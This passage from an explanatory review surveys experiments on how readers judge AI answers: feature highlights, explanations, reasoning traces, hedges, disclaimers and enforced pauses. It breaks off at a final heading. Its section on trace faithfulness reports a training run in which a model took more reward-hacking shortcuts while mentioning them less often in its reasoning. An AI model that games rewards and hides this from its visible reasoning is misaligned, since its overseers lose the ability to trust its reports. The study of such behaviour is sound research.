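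Llama 3 8B had to complete the sentence "Therefore, Mira is not completely" after text saying that Mira was a violinist, that all violinists are musicians, and that no musician is completely silent on stage. The unaltered model's most likely next token was "silent". With rebuilt activity at layer 12, it was an exclamation mark, and with rebuilt activity at layer 24, it was "silent" again. Over a large set of texts, the most likely next token stayed the same only 0.8% of the time with layer 4 rebuilt, and 67% of the time with layer 30 rebuilt.

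Those figures depend on the model, the autoencoder and the number of features kept. In GPT-2 Small, an older model, the layers differed much less. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also used the same rule for keeping the strongest features in every autoencoder, which may not suit all of them. But even at the best layer they tested in Llama 3 8B, the rebuilt activity changed the most likely token about a third of the time. A list of features from that layer could therefore miss something that determined the model's next word.

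This problem is smaller for the detector of AI-written text because its final step uses only the features. An ordinary language model writes its answer without the autoencoder, so the features only approximate the model's internal computation.

### A correct label is not a fact-check

Even without these errors, a reader might learn nothing from the highlights about whether the answer is true. One feature in the detector is labelled "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", a label that scored 0.860. The feature fired in 54,293 peer reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. It is therefore excellent evidence of who wrote a review, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer's criticisms are sound.

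The same would be true of many features that look more relevant. A feature for dietary advice to cancer patients could fire equally on "avoid high-fat foods" and "eat high-fat foods". Its card would correctly show that the model had detected the subject, but the patient would still not know which advice to follow. A card might sometimes expose an irrelevant influence, such as a feature for weight-loss tips, but to see the problem the patient would have to know that such tips don't apply to pancreatic cancer.

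A feature is useful as a warning only if it has a known connection with errors. SAEfarer can rank features by how often the news classifier was wrong on the articles where they fired. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that these rankings show correlations, not causes, but a warning does not need to identify the cause of an error. They could calculate the rankings because every article already had a topic label to compare with the model's choice. For medical or legal answers, someone would first have to check many statements, as researchers do when they train probes to output a doubt score. Readers could then see how often the model had been wrong when a feature fired, which would help them judge the answer more than the feature's name would.

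## Do explanations and visible reasoning help readers tell right from wrong?

Chatbots explain most of their answers in ordinary prose, which anyone can read, whereas feature cards take some training to interpret. An explanation could help a reader who cannot check the answer itself, because it may contain something easier to check, such as a familiar fact or a simple sum. But an explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing, as Bansal and colleagues found with law-school admission questions.

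### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and half were wrong. Some replies were a one-sentence answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never found out which answers were right.

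ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the fact. The researchers gave it an answer, right or wrong, and asked why it was correct.

In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show sensitivity and leaning, calculated from the published rates.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
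| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The values therefore don't apply to ordinary questions, but the differences between the rows are still informative.

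Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost five. Participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) rose slightly, though this could easily be chance, and they became clearly more inclined to accept answers overall. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. Without sources, they rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost the same, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7.

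Explanations also made people less curious. When no sources were given, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 68% of unexplained answers but only 28% of explained ones, and the figures were nearly the same whether the answer was right or wrong. In the car-search experiment, most people who recovered from the wrong measurement did so by asking again, so people who ask fewer follow-up questions could miss more errors.

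Sources had a better effect, raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten. The links led to real, relevant pages whose information was mostly accurate, unlike the random citations that Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed some of their participants. People still opened a link for only about a quarter of the replies that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a link answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway.

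Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the sources' protection against wrong answers. People accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers that came with both, almost as many as when they saw only the answer.

### When the explanation contradicts the answer

Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader who knows nothing about South America can still see from those figures that the share is roughly half.

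People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is good evidence that readers can use an explanation to catch an error on a subject they know nothing about. But the contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would have led people to reject right answers too.

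The effect was also modest. About 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, compared with about 73% for wrong answers with no explanation, averaged over replies with and without sources. A visible contradiction therefore cancelled the extra persuasion that an explanation brings, but lowered acceptance only slightly further.

Asking the model for more explanation may not help either. In an earlier part of the same study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions by chatting freely with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in the end in nine of them. The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but they were more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

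One participant did better by following up on an inconsistency. After noticing that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, the participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. These cases involve so few people that they only illustrate what can happen.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

An older experiment shows that an average can hide large differences. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half true and half false, in one of five groups of 16. Of the five groups, one had no help, another had ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third had a paragraph from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5,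 that gave a verdict and explained it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

| Share of claims judged correctly | No help | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, those with explanations did worse than people with no help, accepting about 65% of its false verdicts. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

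Explanations would look like the better aid if the model were more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time and these rates stayed the same, people with explanations would judge about 84% of claims correctly, and people with passages about 78%. But people with explanations would still accept about two thirds of the model's errors.

The experiment had no group that saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", so it cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanation and how much from being told an answer.

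A fourth group saw a two-sided explanation, in which ChatGPT wrote one paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was false. Participants saw the paragraphs side by side, with no verdict. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than with the Wikipedia passages. Showing the passages with the ordinary explanation was no better than showing the passages alone.

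The weakness of two-sided explanations is that one side is always an argument for something false. For example, one true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When ChatGPT argued against this claim, it counted proposed future missions as visits and wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". An attentive reader could spot the second mistake and conclude that the case against the claim was weak. A model that argues more skilfully would give the reader fewer such clues.

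### Five ways to present an exam answer

Models now often write a reasoning trace, which may run to many pages, before they answer. Many products show users the trace or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues compared traces and summaries with after-the-fact explanations in the experiment on engineering entrance problems introduced in the first section. Each of the five groups had 25 people, half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

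All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, an open model whose full reasoning trace is available. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the full trace, and a third saw a summary of it by GPT-4o mini instead. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One group's explanations argued only that the answer was correct, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

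| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

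In a study by Palod and colleagues, people's acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points with traces, while their acceptance of wrong answers did not change. Sensitivity was about the same with traces as with two-sided explanations, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this for traces. If traces only persuaded, people would have accepted more wrong answers too.

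Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results, false trust was highest with the answer alone. They attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it also implies that every kind of explanation gave them something useful.

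People who saw traces were more willing to accept answers in general, while people who saw two-sided explanations were about as willing as those who saw no explanation. One-sided explanations come closest to what Palod and colleagues describe, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more for right ones.

The sample is too small to rank the five displays. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so two d′ values could differ by as much as 0.5 by chance, and the largest gap in the table is 0.42. The seven-point difference between traces and two-sided explanations in the share of wrong answers accepted could also easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no good reason to think traces are useless, and only weak evidence that any of the displays help.

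If the differences are real, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. At the rates in the table, readers with two-sided explanations would accept about 23 of the 50 wrong answers, compared with 27 for readers with traces. But readers with two-sided explanations would also reject about 69 more right answers, or around 20 for each additional error they caught. That ratio might be acceptable for drug doses but would be too high for homework.

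### Helpful traces and unhelpful ones

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful, even though these were written by a model that had not produced the answer. The figures were 72% for the two-sided explanations, 64% for the summaries and 57% for the traces, which were the only text that had been part of producing the answer.

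These ratings offer some support for the worry about persuasion. The published figures can be used to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each group of ratings.

| Display and rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| Two-sided explanation, rated helpful | 73% | 45% |
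| Two-sided explanation, rated unhelpful | 52% | 50% |

People accepted nearly every answer when they found its reasoning trace helpful. Most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from cases where they disliked the trace and became suspicious. Their suspicion had some basis, since about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A hard-to-follow trace may sometimes be a sign that the problem was hard for the model.

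However, people gave these ratings after judging the answer. Accepting an answer may have led them to rate the trace as helpful, and rejecting it may have led them to rate the trace as unhelpful. The table therefore cannot show that a helpful trace causes people to accept wrong answers. Two-sided explanations still look different, because people who found them helpful still rejected more than half of the wrong answers.

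### Does it matter how well the reader knows the problem?

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report accuracy and false trust for each level of familiarity.

| Shown with the answer | Knew it: accuracy / false trust | Might solve it: accuracy / false trust | Could not solve it: accuracy / false trust |
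|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who said they knew the solution were most accurate when they saw no explanation. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, so an explanation could only confirm their view or change it. They were least accurate with reasoning traces and two-sided explanations, which may have made them doubt correct judgements.

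Two-sided explanations gave the best results for people who thought they might solve the problem, perhaps because they could follow both arguments and see which was stronger. Among people who could not solve the problem at all, the full trace gave the best results on both measures, with two-sided explanations close behind. One-sided explanations hardly helped this group, lowering false trust only from 54.3% with no explanation to 53.6%.

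The last group is the most relevant to readers who cannot check an answer. But each condition had only 200 judgements, divided among three levels of familiarity, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The larger pattern is more credible. People who could not solve the problem did no better than guessing when they saw only the answer, and most of the explanations seem to have helped them somewhat.

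### Which flaws in reasoning do readers notice?

Flaws in a trace or explanation can help a reader only if the reader notices them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people do. They had GPT-4V reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable in 400 everyday moral situations, each presented with a picture and a short text. They left some of this reasoning intact and edited the rest so that it omitted an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Each of 800 people then read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

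| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Taking the 15.5% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. These values are high compared with those for the exam problems, but the task was easier. The researchers asked people directly about errors, and readers could check an invented detail against the picture in front of them. Someone reading about a drug has no such picture. To spot a contradiction, though, a reader needs only the text, which fits Kim and colleagues' result with Theta.

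Missing steps are the hardest flaw to notice and also appear to be the most common. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine unedited reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Many of these may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious. But an omission can be decisive. For example, an explanation of why cancer patients should avoid fat could be consistent and say only true things about fat, yet never mention that pancreatic cancer makes it hard to take in enough calories.

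People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99. Agreement with the model's moral verdict followed the same pattern. People may stop looking for errors once they agree with a verdict, or they may disagree because they have found an error. Park and colleagues measured agreement and error detection at the same time and do not claim to know which came first. The situations had no certain right answer, so the experiment concerns flaws in reasoning more than false conclusions.

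The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps", in 47.0% with neutral wording and in 40.5% with words such as "definitely". Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that confident wording reduces scrutiny. The three figures average about 46%, well below the 58% average for the flawed texts, so they must include the flawless texts too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in any text, flawed or not, without necessarily making them worse at telling the two apart.

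Software also had trouble detecting missing steps, but its performance depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked a model a general question about errors, it found 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the flawless texts. When they listed the kinds of error to look for, it found 79% of the omissions with the same false-alarm rate. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the flawless texts. The list therefore made the model better at telling flawed texts from flawless ones, whereas the narrower question mostly made it flag more texts of both kinds. Park and colleagues did not give human readers such a list, though this would be easy to try.

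### When the reader knows something the model does not

Most readers know something about the matter they are asking about. A patient may know nothing about cancer treatment but know exactly how much weight they have lost. An answer based on incomplete information could be wrong in a way only the patient can detect.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether visible reasoning interferes with the use of such knowledge. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether job candidates would be hired. The right answers came from a formula that combined ratings for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality. Participants learned the pattern from ten past cases. They made each prediction alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and could change their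 answer.

For the first 20 candidates, neither the participant nor the AI had the personality rating. For the next 20, only the participant had it, and the researchers told participants this. One group saw the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation alone. A second group also read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third read three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
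|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, neither knew personality | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, only the person knew it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two phases, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in all three groups disagreed with the AI more often once they had the extra knowledge. But those who saw reasoning disagreed less than those who did not, even though they had already made their own prediction and knew the AI lacked the most important fact. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations affected confidence.

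Chen and colleagues interpret the smaller gain in accuracy as a sign that the reasoning crowded out knowledge. But the gain is the difference between two phases, and they also report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was sensible. That alone would make the gain smaller, even if reasoning had no effect on accuracy in the second phase. The agreement rates are therefore clearer evidence. In the second phase, the AI was designed to be less accurate than a person who used all three ratings, so the additional four points of agreement probably did some harm.

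The same willingness to follow the AI helped people in one phase and hurt them in the other. They could not tell from the AI's reasoning whether following it would help, because the reasoning covered only the two ratings that the AI had. Real explanations have the same limitation when a user leaves something out of the question, since an explanation can be sensible throughout and still lead to the wrong conclusion for that person.

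### Why a trace may not show what the model did

People who cannot follow a model's reasoning in detail may still take it as evidence of how the model reached its answer. A long reasoning trace with several checks, for example, suggests careful work. This inference is sound only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what led the model to its answer.

A model's visible reasoning, or trace, may not accurately show how it reached its answer. The trace can influence the answer that follows, but it does not show the model's internal computation. Training mainly rewards correct final answers, which a model can produce without accurately describing how it got there. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models produced correct answers after meaningless intermediate text, and others in which correct traces were only loosely associated with correct answers.

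An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a reader checks every step of a proof and finds it valid, the conclusion holds however the model found it. Kim and colleagues therefore use "explanation" to mean an account of why the answer is correct, without assuming that it describes how the model works. Faithfulness matters most to readers who cannot judge the steps and trust the answer because the process looks careful.

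Training can also make a trace less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for one of its newest models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its trace. The results, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes, concern reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

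During the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the traces would have thought the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the trace was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the trace caused the change.

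A developer can avoid putting this kind of pressure on traces, but even at the start of the run, traces omitted about one shortcut in nine. The result also concerns shortcuts in training tasks, and a model can take a shortcut and still give a true answer, or reason honestly and give a false one. Most users of commercial models don't see full traces anyway, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show summaries instead. A summary could leave out a doubt or a shortcut that the model wrote down, without the reader being able to tell.

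## Do warnings, hedged wording and enforced pauses help?

Designers put a disclaimer under the chat window, or a 30-second wait before the answer appears, to make readers more careful, hoping they will then find the errors themselves. Unlike explanations, highlights and reasoning traces, these measures add no information about the answer. Hedged wording can work the same way, but if the model hedges more often when it is wrong, the hedging does add information.

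### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of hedged wording. Some of the same researchers later ran the "Theta" experiment on explanations. In the 2024 study, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw plain answers. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

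| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects, and the paper concludes that the exact wording matters. The evidence for this is thin, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The impersonal hedge also had the larger effect on agreement when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group.

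An exploratory analysis separates right answers from wrong ones. The values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from its statistical estimates of the rates.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
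| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Putting a first-person hedge on an answer made people less willing to accept it but no better at judging it. Yet people who saw these hedges on some answers judged even the unhedged ones better than people who never saw a hedge. Seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful throughout the session, or the group may have happened to include more careful people. The group reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, which suggests that hedges prompted some extra checking.

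The Copilot answers date from July 2023, and there is no known close replication with a newer model. In real use, hedges that matched the model's confidence, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, could be more helpful than random ones. But models do not hedge that reliably by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which they hedged little and inconsistently. Companies also have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, since people who saw them were less keen to use the system.

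### A disclaimer, highlights and unstated answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids on the same tasks. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again.

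One group saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding them to verify the information because the model might lack context. Another group saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. A third group had to work out the answer themselves, because the advice gave an argument without its conclusion or a calculation without its last step. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

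| | Logic: good advice followed | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: sensitivity (d′) | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 93% | 77% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlights and omitted answers significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed good advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. With the jars, omitting the answer clearly reduced the use of both good and bad advice, probably because many people did not bother to finish the sum.

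The disclaimer looks best on the logic questions, where people followed more good advice and less bad advice. Bo and colleagues report that it was the only aid to improve appropriate reliance, which they measured as the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio can rise just because people become stricter, but d′ was also higher here. More seriously, the researchers tested the ratio 12 times (three aids, each on the logic task and at three thresholds for the jars) without correcting for multiple tests, and only one result was significant (p = 0.04). Each condition had about 170 usable logic answers, so d′ could differ by around 0.5 by chance. It is also unclear how the disclaimer would have worked, since people spent about as long on advice with it as on plain advice.

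Participants rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only in the group that saw highlighted words. The disclaimer again did better, as it was the only condition in which people who switched to the model's answer gained significantly less confidence after bad advice than after good advice.

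### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the best-known disclaimer on 186 medical students. The students chose between two possible diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases. After each choice, they read feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, in favour of the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent version of the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

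These students already gave the advice about half the weight that people in earlier advice experiments typically did, so a warning had little room to lower their reliance further. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial measured only willingness to follow advice and could not show whether the warning helped anyone spot errors.

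Other warnings have changed people's opinion of AI without reliably reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that gave flattering, agreeable advice about personal matters. A label saying only that the adviser was an AI did not change how people saw it. Labels that described the flattery and its effects did, but they did not reliably make people less susceptible to the chatbot's advice. One suggested reason is that people believe such warnings apply to others but doubt that they apply to themselves. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result for factual misinformation, where discrediting AI as a source lowered general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the effect of particular false claims.

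AI errors may mislead people even after long training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

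### What a general warning costs

A warning that appears on every answer contains no information about which answers are wrong. If readers respond only by becoming stricter, they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The first section's hypothetical reader accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. If a warning reduced acceptance of wrong answers to 40% without changing the reader's sensitivity, the reader would accept only about 62% of right answers.

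Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of right answers, a is the drop in acceptance of right answers and b is the drop for wrong ones, then

right answers lost per extra error caught = (p × a) ÷ [(1 − p) × b]

Here a is 13.4 points and b is 15. With a model that is right half the time, as in many experiments, the reader loses about 0.9 right answers for each extra error caught, so the warning slightly improves overall accuracy. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the reader loses 17 right answers for each extra error caught. At the rates within each group of the medical experiment, a reader using a model that is right 95% of the time would lose about seven right answers per extra error caught if first-person hedges were placed randomly, and about 15 if the hedges were impersonal.

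A reader can avoid losing right answers by checking doubtful answers instead of discarding them. In the example, the warning makes the reader doubt roughly 135 more of every 1,000 answers from the better model. If every check worked, the reader would keep all the right answers and find seven or eight more errors. But about 127 of the 135 checks would only confirm that the model was right, and people who repeatedly find nothing wrong may stop checking. Bo and colleagues raise this worry about their own disclaimer, which participants saw only a few times.

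### Answering first, or waiting

Designers can also build a delay or an extra task into the interface to interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It began in fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

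Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In the three forcing versions, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

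When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions and 27% in the forcing versions, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Forcing therefore undid only part of the harm from wrong suggestions. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another.

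Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time in the ordinary versions and 57% in the forcing versions. The average moved so little that people must have done worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from roughly 72% to 67%. That loss is smaller than the 16-point drop in over-reliance, so forcing may have improved people's judgement as well as making them less willing to accept the AI's suggestions. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, the same changes would mean people lost about six right answers for each additional wrong suggestion they resisted.

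Buçinca and colleagues also found that people over-relied less on the AI with the designs they liked less and trusted less. However, the average differences in ratings were small, and only the complexity rating differed significantly between ordinary and forcing designs. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from forcing when the researchers scored the whole decision, including the replacement. People who enjoy such thinking less gained almost as much when the researchers scored only whether they identified the carbohydrate source.

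### Forcing people to think about a language model's answer

Language models can write several pages, so people may have more to check than one ingredient in a meal. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer texts. Its 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving final feedback, some had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, and some did both. The rest only clicked "Proceed".

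In the simple comparison, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but not significantly more accurate than people who clicked "Proceed". After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the same group was the least accurate, with less than half the odds of accurate feedback. Texts with errors also changed from harder to judge in the first analysis to easier in the second, as would happen if the second had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right. Neither ranking is a safe basis for design. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although the simple comparison showed no significant gain from it.

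Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) discusses work on hallucinations that had people read the source, highlight text or write their own version first, and warns that such steps may worsen uncritical acceptance of AI output. One difficulty is that an enforced step makes people spend time on a text without giving them the knowledge to judge it. For example, someone who knows nothing about pancreatic cancer may still accept mistaken advice to avoid fat after a 30-second wait.

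A pause may be more useful if it appears only when people are likely to be careless. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses with help from a simulated AI, and asked them after each problem how much they trusted it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Pausing people when their trust was high made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but pauses did not make people with low trust less likely to reject correct ones. The main findings also held with a real language model.

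This method adapts to how much the reader trusts the AI, not to whether the answer on the screen is accurate. The researchers could not predict trust well enough from people's behaviour alone, so a product might have to keep asking readers how much they trust it. As in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, which ordinary readers seldom find out.

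### When do people check?

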